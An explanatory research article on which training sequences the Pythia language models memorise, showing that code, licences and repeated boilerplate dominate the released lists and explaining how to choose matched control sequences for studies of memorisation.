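# Code, licences and boilerplate in Pythia's memorised sequences, and how to match controls to them

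## What are Pythia's memorised sequences, and how were they found?

Pythia is a family of open language models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023 to study how such models learn. A memorised sequence is a passage of training text that a Pythia model reproduces word for word when given the text just before it. EleutherAI has published a list of these passages for each model, and researchers use these lists to study where and how language models store text. Program code, licences, repeated headers and numbered lists make up a much larger share of the listed passages than of the training text as a whole. A researcher who compares the listed passages with ordinary prose can therefore mistake the difference between code and prose for an effect of memorisation.

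### The models and their training text

Language models work on tokens, which can be short words, pieces of longer words, punctuation marks or runs of spaces. Given a string of tokens, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one, appends it to the string and repeats. It involves no randomness, so the same prompt should always produce the same output.

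In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes: 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each size has two versions. The standard version was trained on one pass through the Pile, a public text collection of about 300 billion tokens. For the deduplicated version, the team first removed near-copies from the Pile, using a method that estimates how much two texts overlap. This left 207 billion tokens, which these models went through about one and a half times so that both versions had the same amount of training.

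Within each version of Pythia, all models trained on the same data in the same order. The team published that order and a tool for reconstructing it, so anyone can look up which text a model saw at a given step. An exhaustive search for memorised text depends on this lookup, which few other model families allow.

The Pile predates Pythia. Gao, Biderman and colleagues assembled it from 22 sources, which their paper, *The Pile*, calls components and later work usually calls subsets. It contains 825 GiB of mostly English text. They repeated the sources they rated most highly, up to three times in one pass, so a subset's share of training can exceed its share of the raw text. Six of the subsets matter most for what follows.

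| Pile subset | Contents | Weight (% of bytes) | Copies in one pass | Mean document size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC | Web pages | 18.11 | 1 | 4.33 KiB |
| PubMed Central | Full biomedical articles | 14.40 | 2 | 30.55 KiB |
| GitHub | Open-source code | 7.59 | 1 | 5.25 KiB |
| FreeLaw | US court opinions | 6.12 | 1.5 | 15.06 KiB |
| Stack Exchange | Questions and answers, many on programming | 5.13 | 2 | 2.16 KiB |
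| DM Mathematics | Short mathematical problems with answers | 1.24 | 2 | 8.00 KiB |

These weights are shares of bytes. The number of tokens per byte varies between subsets, so GitHub's share of the tokens, and of the training sequences, may not be 7.59%. The weights also apply only to the standard Pile. Deduplication removed nearly a third of the tokens, and it may not have removed the same proportion from every subset.

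### The test

An overlapping team, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, searched for memorised text and described the search in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, also from 2023. They ran the following test on every training sequence, a block of 2,049 tokens.

1. Keep the first 64 tokens of the sequence and ignore the rest.
2. Give the model the first 32 of these. This is the prompt.
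3. Let the model generate 32 tokens by greedy decoding.
4. Compare them, position by position, with the 32 tokens that really come next. This is the continuation.

The proportion of positions that agree is the memorisation score. If S is the training sequence and G the model's output, then

score = (1/32) × Σ 1(S₃₂₊ᵢ = G₃₂₊ᵢ), with i running from 1 to 32,

where 1(...) counts 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. A sequence with a score of exactly 1 is 32-extractable, and only those sequences count as memorised. The authors illustrate the score with invented sentences and a ten-word continuation. Where the true text has Jane Doe, "she" and the United States, and the output has John Doe, "he" and the United Kingdom, seven words in ten still agree and the score is 0.7. The model has plainly picked up the form of the sentence, yet the sequence would not make the list.

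There is no theoretical reason for choosing 32 tokens. In the paper that introduced the models, Biderman and colleagues say they chose both lengths "largely arbitrarily", and that trying every reasonable pair would have taken about as much computation as retraining all the models. Two results in the memorisation paper offer some reassurance about the choice. Scores for the 12B model show a marked spike at 1, where a steady chance of error at each token would have produced a smooth decline, so Biderman and colleagues infer that a typical memorised passage runs well past the 32 tokens they checked. Their comparisons between model sizes also came out much the same when they required twice as many matching tokens.

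By this test, the standard 12B model memorised 1.62% of its training sequences, or about 2.4 million out of about 146 million. The deduplicated models memorised slightly less, and the authors suspect that the extra half pass over the data cancelled part of the benefit of removing copies. Memorised sequences are spread evenly through training, so a sequence's place in the training order is a poor predictor of whether the model will reproduce it.

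The tested window seldom starts where a document starts. Training software shuffles the documents, joins them end to end and cuts the result every 2,049 tokens. At the average rate that Gao and colleagues measured with an earlier tokeniser, 2,049 tokens correspond to roughly 6.8 KiB of text, while the mean Pile document is 5.91 KiB long. A window can begin halfway through a function or a sentence. It can also contain the end of one document and the start of another, possibly from a different subset; on those averages, about one 64-token window in 28 does. GitHub files are much shorter than PubMed Central articles, so document openings are nearly six times as frequent per byte in GitHub, and licence headers usually appear in those openings.

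### The released list

The list is available as EleutherAI's *pythia-memorized-evals* dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes it as containing all the 32-extractable samples in the Pile. That is true only of the text tested, which was 64 tokens, or about 3%, of each training sequence. A model may well reproduce a passage from the untested 97% of a sequence that isn't on the list.

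Each entry's index gives the sequence's position in the fixed training order, so the rest of its text can be looked up in the published training data. Other facts about the sequence have to come from elsewhere. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) took each sequence's duplicate count from a second dataset. This count is the number of times the sequence's 32-token continuation occurs in the training corpus. They mention no field for the Pile subset, and they removed code by screening the text for characters typical of code.

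Prashanth and colleagues also did not examine the subset as a possible influence on memorisation. The factors they examined include duplicate count, the frequency of individual tokens, compressibility and how predictable the text is to the model. The original search did not need subset labels, and Biderman and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not consider what the training text contained. Readers will probably need to establish separately whether a listed sequence came from GitHub or FreeLaw.

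### Why researchers pair memorised sequences with controls

Any text produces activity in all of a model's layers, so recording that activity while the model recites a licence cannot alone show which part of it is due to reciting. Researchers therefore also run controls, which are training sequences the model does not reproduce, and look for layers or smaller components that behave differently on the two sets. They attribute the difference to memorisation.

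Eichin and colleagues used this design in September 2026. For each model they took 32 sequences from each of four groups, defined by whether the sequence was memorised and whether its duplicate count was above five. One of their measurements was how closely the change that a sequence would make to the model's parameters during training points in the direction that improves the prediction of that same sequence. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, the controls in the 1B model averaged about 0.18 through most of later training, memorised sequences with few duplicates about 0.25, and memorised sequences with many duplicates between 0.3 and 0.4. The 0.25 can be interpreted only by comparison with the controls' 0.18. Based on the same comparison made layer by layer, they attributed much of the learning of memorised text to the model's lower layers.

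Setting selected parameters to zero stopped the model from reproducing memorised sequences, but damage to the whole model would have done the same. The controls were therefore used a second time, to check whether the model still predicted them about as well as before. It did for the smaller interventions.

A sequence can be a control for one model but not for another, because models differ in what they memorise. Of the sequences that the standard 12B model memorised, the 6.9B model reproduced 79.5% and the 70M model 19.7%, according to Biderman and colleagues. About four fifths of the 12B model's memorised sequences would therefore qualify as controls for the 70M model. Comparing memorised sequences with controls also assumes that the two sets differ in little besides memorisation. If one set is largely code and the other prose, a component that responds to indentation will look like one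 that stores memorised text.

### Known faults

Prashanth and colleagues left out the deduplicated 160M model because its list of memorised sequences looked like an outlier. They did not establish whether this came from a bug in the data or a real property of the model. The same model looks unremarkable in earlier figures from Biderman and colleagues. It reproduced 30.4% of what the deduplicated 12B model memorised, compared with 21.8% for the 70M model and 42.2% for the 410M model. This makes a fault in the released file somewhat more likely than an oddity of the model, although overlap with the largest model is only one measure and could miss a lot. Eichin and colleagues kept the 160M model in their experiments. A study that draws a trend across model sizes should at least report the result with and without it.

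The second fault affects every size that Eichin and colleagues tried. When they reran the test on sequences sampled from the list, between 10 and 20% failed, though only a small fraction of the tokens were wrong. They attribute the failures to small numerical differences between their hardware and software and those of the original run. This is plausible because greedy decoding takes the most probable token however narrow its lead. A rounding difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen, and one wrong token in 32 is enough to fail the sequence. If such errors occurred independently at each token, a rate of 0.3 to 0.7% per token would account for all the failures.

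That percentage comes from only 64 memorised sequences per model, with code already screened out, so the failure rate for the code on the list remains unknown. The same rounding differences presumably also keep some sequences off the list that would pass on another machine. Researchers can correct for these differences with little compute by rerunning the 32-token test on their own hardware, for both the memorised sequences and the controls, and dropping any sequence whose result changes.

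The files have changed since their first release. EleutherAI later uploaded data named "deduped.1b.new", apparently a new version of the list for the deduplicated 1B model. Two studies of that model may therefore have started from different lists, which is a good reason to record the exact file and revision.

### Prompt length

A longer prompt gives the model more context, so more sequences count as memorised. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2024) measured this effect on 100,000 Pythia training sequences. The paper split each sequence near its middle, at token 1,024, which leaves room for long prompts. In the test behind the released list, the prompt starts at the first token of a sequence, so no earlier text can be added. With the 50-token continuation held fixed, the 6.9B model reproduced a larger share of the sequences as the prompt grew to 500 tokens.

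However, More and colleagues found sequences that the model reproduced after a short prompt but not after a longer one, so using all prompt lengths extracted more sequences than using the longest alone. Accepting outputs that were 95% similar to the original, instead of requiring an exact match, also doubled the extraction rate for continuations of 500 tokens.

*AI Data Extraction Lab 1*, a June 2026 post by the blogger werew, reports that Pythia 1.4B reproduces 3.6% of training samples when given prompts of 950 tokens, a much higher figure than 1.62%. The overlap figures of Biderman and colleagues imply that the standard 1.4B model memorised about 1% of its sequences under the 32-token test. The longer prompt probably explains much of the gap, but the 3.6% figure appears in the line announcing the post, which does not specify the continuation length or how the samples were chosen. Either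 could change the result considerably.

A model may still have stored part of a sequence that fails the 32-token test, and some controls would count as memorised after a prompt of several hundred tokens. A study that needs controls the model has not memorised in any useful sense can test them with longer prompts, taken from later in the same training sequence, and discard those that the model completes.

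## How much of the memorised set is code, licences and boilerplate?

Most of what Pythia memorises is code or heavily repeated text. When researchers drew equal samples from different parts of the Pile, the 12B model reproduced about 2.8% of the GitHub sequences and 0.5% of the web-page sequences. About 84% of the sequences on the released list for the deduplicated 12B model have a continuation that occurs more than five times in the training corpus. Licences are harder to count because they appear in source files, web pages and documentation, and no Pile subset holds them separately. The best figures for licences come from other model families.

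### Shares by Pile subset

In March 2026, a group of researchers compared memorisation in Pythia with memorisation in several other series of open models. They drew 300,000 sequences from each source in a model's training text and counted those that the model reproduced exactly. They also sorted the sources into three classes. For Pythia, the classes were:

- Structural text, which they define as code and mathematics: GitHub, Stack Exchange, USPTO Backgrounds (from US patents), EuroParl (proceedings of the European Parliament) and Enron Emails.
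- Semi-structural text, of mixed format: PubMed Central, PubMed Abstracts, FreeLaw and NIH ExPorter (summaries of medical research grants).
- Free text, meaning prose: Pile-CC, Wikipedia, ArXiv, DM Mathematics, Project Gutenberg books, Hacker News, PhilPapers and Ubuntu chat logs.

They classified 75.1% of the text the 1B model memorised as structural, compared with 76.3% for the 2.8B model and 74.3% for the 12B model. Another 17 to 19% was semi-structural, and 5.5 to 8.6% was free text.

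The 75% is the share of all structural text, which includes patents, emails and parliamentary speeches as well as code. The definition of structural text also covers mathematics, but the list puts DM Mathematics under free text. The class shares conflict with the researchers' own counts for each subset. GitHub alone supplied 82.8% of the memorised sequences for the 1B and 2.8B models and 78.7% for the 12B model, more than the 75% given for the whole class that contains it. Grouping the 12B counts by the list's classes gives 80% structural, 6% semi-structural and 14% free text.

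The same sum for OpenLLaMA 13B, another model in the comparison, matches the published class shares to within 0.2 percentage points. The error therefore seems to be in how the researchers assigned the Pile subsets to classes, or in how they printed that assignment. The counts by subset add up to the stated totals, so they are the better figures to use.

| Pile subset | 410M | 2.8B | 12B | Share of 12B total |
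|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 4,995 | 7,575 | 8,380 | 78.7% |
| Pile-CC | 411 | 805 | 1,427 | 13.4% |
| FreeLaw | 254 | 369 | 420 | 3.9% |
| USPTO Backgrounds | 25 | 141 | 134 | 1.3% |
| PubMed Central | 116 | 126 | 127 | 1.2% |
| NIH ExPorter | 45 | 45 | 47 | 0.4% |
| Wikipedia | 1 | 29 | 40 | 0.4% |
| Enron Emails | 1 | 26 | 27 | 0.3% |
| Stack Exchange | 9 | 18 | 27 | 0.3% |
| All others | 3 | 13 | 18 | 0.2% |
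| Total | 5,860 | 9,147 | 10,647 | 100% |

GitHub's share of the memorised sequences fell from 85% in the 410M model to 79% in the 12B model. The number of memorised GitHub sequences rose by two thirds between the two models, while the number from Pile-CC more than tripled. A study that uses the same controls for every size of Pythia therefore has a larger mismatch in the small models than in the large ones.

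The 12B model reproduced only 27 sequences from Stack Exchange, despite the site's many programming questions, compared with 8,380 from GitHub. Text about code is evidently not memorised the way source files are. The model reproduced no sequences from DM Mathematics, so memorised structural text in Pythia is almost entirely GitHub text.

### The share of memorised text that is code, and the share of code that is memorised

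These are different quantities, and only the first depends on how much code the sample contained to begin with. Suppose a model memorises a fraction a of all code sequences and a fraction b of all prose sequences, and that code makes up a fraction q of the sample. Then

share of memorised text that is code = (a × q) / (a × q + b × (1 − q)).

Code's share of the memorised text depends on how much of the sample is code, as well as on how often the model memorises it. A hypothetical model memorises 3% of code and 0.3% of prose, so it is ten times as likely to memorise code. In a sample of 10,000 code sequences and 10,000 prose sequences, it reproduces 300 and 30 respectively, and code makes up 91% of the memorised text. If code is a tenth of the corpus, a sample of the same size has 2,000 code sequences and 18,000 prose sequences. The same model then reproduces 60 and 54, and code makes up 53%.

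The 78.7% for GitHub comes from a sample of the first sort, with an equal number of sequences from each of 17 subsets. In the Pile itself, the subsets differ greatly in size. A rough correction is possible for the six subsets whose weights are in the previous section's table. GitHub supplied 81% of the sequences that the 12B model memorised from those six equal samples. Weighting each subset's count by its share of the Pile's bytes lowers GitHub's share to 68% and puts Pile-CC at 27%. GitHub makes up only 14% of the bytes in the six subsets, so code files are still heavily over-represented among the memorised sequences.

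Even the corrected figure is probably too high for the Pile as a whole. The researchers used a version of the Pile without five subsets that raise copyright problems (Books3, BookCorpus2, OpenSubtitles, YouTube Subtitles and OpenWebText2), which are mostly books, subtitles and web pages. Any memorised sequences from these subsets would lower GitHub's share, but it is hard to guess by how much. Popular books and lyrics can occur in many copies, so a model might reproduce them more often than other prose.

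The counts also imply a much lower rate of memorisation than the original search found, which is another reason for caution. With the same weights, the 12B model reproduced about 0.6% of the text in the six subsets, whereas Biderman and colleagues found 1.62% for the standard 12B model across all training sequences. Differences in how the two groups cut the text into sequences, or in the copies of the Pile they used, might explain some of the gap. So the samples are better evidence of which subsets Pythia memorises most readily than of the composition of the released list.

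### Other model families

Pythia's skew is unusually strong. The March 2026 comparison included the OpenLLaMA models, which were trained on a different open collection, and three generations of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. The table gives the published share of structural text and the share that came from the main code collection alone.

| Model series | Structural text | Main code collection |
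|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1B to 12B | 74–76% | 79–83% |
| OpenLLaMA, 3B to 13B | 59–66% | 58–66% |
| OLMo 1, 1B and 7B | 51–58% | 35–49% |
| OLMo 2, 7B to 32B | 40–45% | 20–23% |

The researchers measured the structural shares for OpenLLaMA and OLMo with a little noise added to the models' internal activity. The same noise changed Pythia's shares by less than half a percentage point.

Mathematics makes up a larger share of the memorised text in OLMo 2 than in Pythia. Of the text the 13B model memorised, 21% came from code and 23% from the mathematical sources in the structural class, so more than half of its memorised structural text was not program code. A quarter of its memorised text came from a source called flan, which the researchers counted as free text, though they noted that it may contain documents of various types.

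The differences between families are hard to interpret because equal sampling makes each class's share depend on how finely the corpus was divided. OLMo 3's training text came in 48 parts, including 15 programming languages and 24 topics of web text, and each part contributed the same number of sequences. Merging the 15 languages into one part would have cut the amount of code in the sample by more than nine tenths without changing the model. The lower figures for OLMo 1 and 2 may reflect real differences in training, but they do not establish that those models are less biased towards code.

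### Code against prose

Prashanth and colleagues measured the second quantity, the share of code that is memorised, for the deduplicated Pythia models. They drew a random 3% of the Pile's training sequences and used a trained classifier to select sequences that were clearly code or clearly prose. They then calculated the proportion of code and the proportion of prose that each model had memorised. These proportions do not depend on how much of the Pile is code, so they do not need the correction described above.

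Code was more likely than prose to be memorised at every model size and training stage examined. The rates appear only on a graph, so the ratio between them is known only approximately.

Code also had the higher rate within each of the paper's three categories of memorised text. A sequence counts as recitation if its duplicate count is above five, reconstruction if it merely repeats or counts upwards, and recollection in all other cases. Code had the higher rate even for recollection, where there are few exact copies and no simple template. Removing duplicated and templated sequences from both the memorised set and the controls will therefore probably still leave too much code in the memorised set.

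The rates exclude sequences that the classifier could not confidently categorise. These could plausibly include web pages full of markup, configuration files and lists of part numbers.

### What the memorised text looks like

Prashanth and colleagues describe recited prose as largely web page boilerplate, liturgy, software licences and other legal text. They also print examples from each category: a Bible verse, a court opinion quoting the Supreme Court's decision in *Celotex Corp. v. Catrett*, the strapline of a lifestyle blog and a list of the tribes of Israel. The Bible verse has a duplicate count of 175 and the strapline 52.

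Reconstructed sequences classified as prose are often chapter indexes. One example counts from 181 to 202, and another runs through section numbers from 28-63 to 28-78. A third lists successive seasons of a Turkish football league, with only the years changing. These passages are neither prose nor program code, but a classifier with only those two options has to label them as one or the other.

The examples of recollection all have duplicate counts of five or lower. They include a passage from the Gospel of Luke, a numbered list of factors in a child custody case, and a statement of the legal standard for overturning a state court's decision, complete with its citation. The tokeniser may have split such texts unusually, making common strings look rare, but the paper's statistical tests contradicted this explanation. The paper conjectures instead that the model has learned slight variations,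 such as different translations of scripture or different paragraph numbers in legal texts. If so, a passage can have a low duplicate count because its exact wording is rare, even when other versions of it are common.

Much of the recited code is web page templates in HTML, CSS or JavaScript. The most frequent example, with 18,963 copies, is a line from automatically generated Java documentation listing the methods that every Java object inherits. Another, with 227 copies, checks that a subscription number is present before a program continues. Reconstructed code includes numbered checkboxes in a web form and numbered constants in a C header. The recollected examples are similar: a run of functions named mode_custom_5 and mode_custom_6, a table of processor instructions, and an Xcode project file in which long identifiers alternate with the names of icons. Prashanth and colleagues acknowledge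 that most recollected code follows some template, though not one simple enough for their rules to detect.

Only one of the twelve prose examples, an encyclopaedia entry on an Israeli settlement, resembles the informative prose that makes up much of Pile-CC or Wikipedia, and even that has gaps like an unfilled template, with no number after "a population of". Twelve examples are far too few to estimate a proportion, but they show that screening out code would leave a memorised set rich in scripture, legal citations, menus and numbered lists. An ordinary web article would still be a poor control for these.

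### How much of it is repeated text

The three categories are an indirect measure of boilerplate. The next table gives the counts for the deduplicated models and the percentages calculated from those counts.

| Model | Recitation | Reconstruction | Recollection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 362,550 (88.1%) | 30,430 (7.4%) | 18,468 (4.5%) |
| 410M | 690,726 (85.2%) | 46,076 (5.7%) | 74,238 (9.2%) |
| 1B | 878,456 (85.1%) | 49,253 (4.8%) | 105,163 (10.2%) |
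| 1.4B | 887,549 (84.7%) | 49,435 (4.7%) | 111,120 (10.6%) |
| 2.8B | 1,141,180 (84.2%) | 52,416 (3.9%) | 161,620 (11.9%) |
| 6.9B | 1,416,014 (84.3%) | 53,968 (3.2%) | 210,314 (12.5%) |
| 12B | 1,566,369 (83.7%) | 55,114 (2.9%) | 249,733 (13.3%) |

More than four fifths of the memorised sequences at every model size are recitations, so heavily repeated text dominates the list even though these models trained on the deduplicated Pile. The recitation category only roughly matches boilerplate, because it includes famous quotations and Bible verses and leaves out licence headers whose 32-token continuation includes an unusual name or date.

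Recollection grows fastest with model size. The 12B model has more than 13 times as many recollections as the 70M model but fewer than twice as many reconstructions. Small models can apparently continue a list of numbers almost as well as large ones.

For the 12B model, Prashanth and colleagues print different percentages from those above: 84.56% recitation, 4.10% reconstruction and 11.34% recollection. But the counts in the same row give 83.7%, 2.9% and 13.3%. The printed percentages match the counts in every other row.

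The discrepancy affects one of the paper's conclusions. The authors followed the 12B model through training and reported a sudden rise in reconstruction after about 86% of training. They conjecture that this was a breakthrough in handling more complex templates. Their printed percentages show reconstruction rising from 3.01% of memorised text at that point to 4.10% at the end. But the share calculated from their counts fell from 3.01% to 2.95% over the same period, continuing a decline from 4.87% at the first checkpoint they list.

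The number of reconstructed sequences shows no jump either. It grew by 7,400 to 8,200 between consecutive checkpoints, and the last increase, 7,969, was slightly smaller than the one before. The counts fit the trends across both training and model size, while the percentages break both, so the percentages are much more likely to be wrong. If they are, there was no late rise in reconstruction, and recollection ends at 13.3% instead of 11.34%, which somewhat strengthens the paper's main finding about size, that recollection grows fastest.

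### Licences and other document types

None of the counts so far isolates licences. Leybzon's master's thesis, *The Impact of Training Order on Memorization and Forgetting* (2024), sorted text by document type for OLMo 7B. It applied the same 32-token test to about 1.2 million sequences, each from the start of a document, and the final model reproduced 2.19% of them. A second language model then labelled the memorised sequences and an equally large random sample of all the sequences tested.

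Because the random sample represents all the tested text, we can estimate memorisation rates from his percentages. If licences are five times as common among memorised sequences as in the random sample, the model memorises them at five times the average rate of 2.19%.

| Document type | Random sample | Memorised | Implied rate of memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences, terms of use and copyright notices | 1.38% | 6.95% | 11% |
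| Log files and error reports | 0.15% | 0.75% | 11% |
| Configuration files | 0.64% | 1.72% | 5.9% |
| Promotional content | 32.68% | 51.91% | 3.5% |
| Code | 7.15% | 11.05% | 3.4% |
| Forum or wiki entries | 15.00% | 5.36% | 0.8% |
| Religious texts | 2.35% | 0.86% | 0.8% |
| US and international news | 7.15% | 0.22% | 0.07% |

Licences are far more over-represented than code in the text the model memorised, but they make up only 7% of it because they are rare in the training data. The model hardly ever memorises news articles, so a study of OLMo 7B that used them as controls would be comparing memorised text with a different type of document.

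The figures for religious texts conflict with the impression given by Pythia's examples, where scripture is prominent. The corpora differ, and Leybzon had removed repeated sequences before testing. He acknowledges that his labels are imperfect, and the labelling model seems to have used "promotional content" rather freely, since it covers a third of the random sample. Sampling only the openings of documents probably also increases the number of licences and mastheads. The order of the types is more reliable than the exact rates, but neither should be applied to Pythia without checking.

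Within source files, too, models reproduce some parts much more readily than others. Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, tested the StarCoder2 code models on about 900 passages of Java, all of which had more than three duplicates in the training text. Two of the authors labelled the passages by hand. Depending on their size, the models reproduced 69 to 76% of the licences and 68 to 81% of the passages that mainly held data, such as dictionaries, but only 30 to 35% of the program logic and 19 to 30% of the documentation. Every passage was duplicated, so repetition alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap, although the study did not match the types of passage on their exact number of copies.

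Licences made up 14% of the passages tested on the largest model and 22% of those it reproduced, while the share of program logic fell from 43% to 32%. About two thirds of the memorised "code" was therefore not program logic. The proportions in Pythia's memorised GitHub text may differ, because the Pythia test uses shorter passages and does not require duplicates. Even so, it is unsafe to assume that most of the 8,380 GitHub sequences are working code.

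Memorisation also varies by programming language. In the March 2026 comparison, the 7B version of StarCoder, an earlier model trained on code, reproduced 74,377 of its Scala sequences and 20,861 of its Python sequences, from samples of the same size. Python functions would therefore be poor controls for memorised Scala, even though both are GitHub code.

Salerno and colleagues also ran the smallest StarCoder2 model on 917 Java passages from files they had kept separate from its training text. The model reproduced 120 of them, 107 of which were licences. It reproduced 38% of the licences in the set and 2% of everything else. The model had presumably learned the licences from other projects that carried the same wording. Reproducing a licence header is therefore very weak evidence that a model has stored anything else about the particular file that contains it.

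## Why does Pythia reproduce these texts more readily than prose?

Code, licences and boilerplate are generally easier to predict than ordinary prose for three reasons. The same strings recur in thousands of documents, many passages follow an obvious pattern, and strict syntax leaves few choices for the next token. Because the test requires 32 correct tokens in a row, a small advantage at each token becomes a large one over the whole continuation. Researchers disagree about whether text that a model could have predicted anyway counts as memorised, and the answer is probably different for a licence and a numbered list.

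### Repetition

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues measured the effect of repetition in GPT-Neo, an earlier family of models also trained on the Pile. They grouped sequences by number of copies, from 2 to about 900, and drew 1,000 from each group. The share that a model completed exactly rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The models rarely reproduced sequences with only a few copies, but the 2.7B model completed 53.6% of those with 100 copies when given 150 tokens of context.

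Biderman and colleagues removed near-copies from the training data for the deduplicated version of Pythia, using MinHashLSH with a similarity threshold of 0.87. MinHash reduces each document to a short list of numbers. A program can compare two of these lists to estimate the documents' Jaccard similarity, which is the number of short word strings they share divided by the number that occur in either. Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) picks out likely matches, so the program doesn't have to compare every pair of documents.

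This method compares whole documents. If two files each contain n distinct word strings and have s of them in common, then

similarity = s / (2n − s),

and the similarity reaches 0.87 only when s is at least 93% of n. Suppose two GitHub files of average length, 5.25 KiB, share a licence header of 0.6 KiB and nothing else. Their similarity is about 0.6 / (10.5 − 0.6), or 0.06. Both files stay in the corpus, and so do both copies of the header. A thousand different programs under the same licence leave a thousand copies. The method removes copied files and perhaps some very short ones that contain little besides the header.

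A different method deletes any string of 50 tokens that occurs more than once, which should catch most long licence headers. Carlini and colleagues tested this on models from an earlier study, trained on C4, a collection of web pages. For sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original collection, deleting repeated strings cut the memorised share from 3.6% to 1.2%. For sequences with more than about 100 copies, neither this method nor removing near-identical documents helped. Carlini and colleagues suspect that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes misses some copies. Licence headers would be easy to miss, because the year and the copyright holder change from project to project.

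The duplicate counts for the deduplicated Pythia models suggest that much repetition survived deduplication, including the line of Java documentation with 18,963 copies. However, Prashanth and colleagues describe these as counts in the Pile, so they may include copies that deduplication removed.

The Pile also deliberately repeats some subsets, but this explains little of the skew. One pass includes Stack Exchange and PubMed Central twice each and GitHub only once, yet from equal samples the 12B model reproduced far more sequences from GitHub than from the other two combined. Duplicating a whole subset evidently increases memorisation much less than repeating a few strings thousands of times.

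Repetition doesn't guarantee memorisation, either. Carlini and colleagues found strings with thousands of copies that a 6B model failed to reproduce exactly, often because a few unimportant characters differed. They also tested T5, a family of models that learn to fill gaps in text. T5 memorised sequences with 138 to 158 copies more often than those with 159 to 196, because the less repeated group was mostly blank space, which is easy to predict. A text's predictability can therefore outweigh a modest difference in the number of copies.

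### Templates

A template is a pattern with only one sensible continuation. A model that can count will continue "181 182 183" correctly even if that sequence never appeared in training. Prashanth and colleagues wrote tests for two kinds of template, repeating and incrementing.

1. Split the text at spaces, then separate the digits from everything else. Convert hexadecimal and similar numbers to decimal.
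2. Reject the text if it has fewer than three numbers.
3. Choose a cycle length, up to about half the number of pieces, and deal the pieces into that many slots in turn, like cards.
4. Check each slot. It passes if it holds the same text throughout or if its numbers change by a constant step, which may be zero. A slot that mixes text and numbers fails.
5. Accept the text as incrementing if every slot passes and the numbers change in at least one of them. Otherwise, try the next cycle length.

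The test for repeating text splits the text into single characters and accepts it if every slot holds the same character throughout.

One of the paper's examples is a list of section numbers. Its first four entries, "28-63, 28-64, 28-65, 28-66,", split into 16 pieces. A cycle length of two fails, because the first slot receives 28, 63, 28, 64 and so on, with no constant step. A cycle length of four succeeds:

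| Slot | Pieces it receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, 28, 28, 28 | Constant |
| 2 | Four hyphens | Constant |
| 3 | 63, 64, 65, 66 | Rises by 1 |
| 4 | Four commas | Constant |

Suppose the legislature has repealed section 28-66, so the list jumps from 28-65 to 28-67. The third slot then has no constant step and the list fails the test, although 15 of its 16 pieces are as predictable as before. A model that only counts would also get the list wrong. To pass the 32-token test, the model would need to have stored the gap or learned it from similar lists.

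The tests miss many patterns that a reader would spot at once. For example, the paper prints a table of processor instructions in which the hexadecimal codes rise by one from entry to entry and most of the other text stays the same. Because the instruction names change, from "paddusb" to "paddusw", the slot for the names fails and the tests classify the whole passage as having no template. The authors say the tests are not meant to be comprehensive.

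### Constrained syntax

Code that fits no template is still often easier to continue than prose. Every open bracket needs a closing one, a program can use only names that exist, and programmers follow strong conventions about layout and naming. One memorised fragment of a C# program contains `CancellationToken cancellationToken = default(CancellationToken)`. Once the type is known, the variable's name follows from convention and the default value repeats the type, so the line involves very few real choices despite its length. A sentence in a news article could usually continue in several grammatical and plausible ways.

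Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, considered code as a possible category of memorised text for this reason. Prashanth and colleagues did not measure syntax directly, but they found that memorised sequences tend to have much lower perplexity than the rest of the Pile. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token, and a perplexity of 10 means it was on average as uncertain as if choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The lower perplexity of memorised sequences cannot show how much syntax contributes, because training on a passage also lowers its perplexity.

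The exact-match test magnifies any advantage code has. If a model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets all 32 right with probability q³².

| Probability that each token is right | Average number right out of 32 | Probability that all 32 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 31.7 | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 30.4 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 28.8 | 0.03 |

A model with q = 0.99 gets only 10% more tokens right than one with q = 0.90, but it reproduces the whole continuation 21 times as often.

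The same arithmetic applies to the 12B model, which reproduced about 2.8% of the GitHub sequences and 0.5% of those from Pile-CC. If every sequence within a subset were equally hard, these rates would correspond to q = 0.894 for GitHub and q = 0.846 for Pile-CC. An advantage of about five percentage points per token would then be enough to make the model reproduce almost six times as many sequences. Sequences within a subset vary greatly in difficulty, so these values of q are only an illustration, but they show that a large gap in memorisation rates does not require a large gap in predictability.

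Treating the tokens as independent is also a simplification. Once a model has produced the first few words of a licence correctly, the context identifies the licence and the remaining words become nearly certain. Long runs of correct tokens are therefore more common than q³² implies, which is consistent with the spike of perfect scores in the original search. Greedy decoding should also give the same result every time for any single sequence, so q describes an average over many sequences.

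### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

These ideas underlie the three categories that Prashanth and colleagues use: recitation (at least six copies in the corpus), reconstruction (repeating or incrementing text) and recollection (the rest). The rule about duplicates applies first, as Dentan and colleagues show in their decision tree for the scheme. A list of numbers with six copies is therefore a recitation, even though a model could produce it by counting. Reconstructions make up only about 3% of the 12B model's memorised sequences, but this share includes only sequences with fewer than six copies, so it understates how many follow a template.

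The rules describe the text, not the model's output, so they also apply to sequences the model fails to reproduce. Prashanth and colleagues call a sequence a "candidate" for its category whether or not the model reproduces it. For example, a control that has many copies but that the model fails to reproduce can be a recitation candidate.

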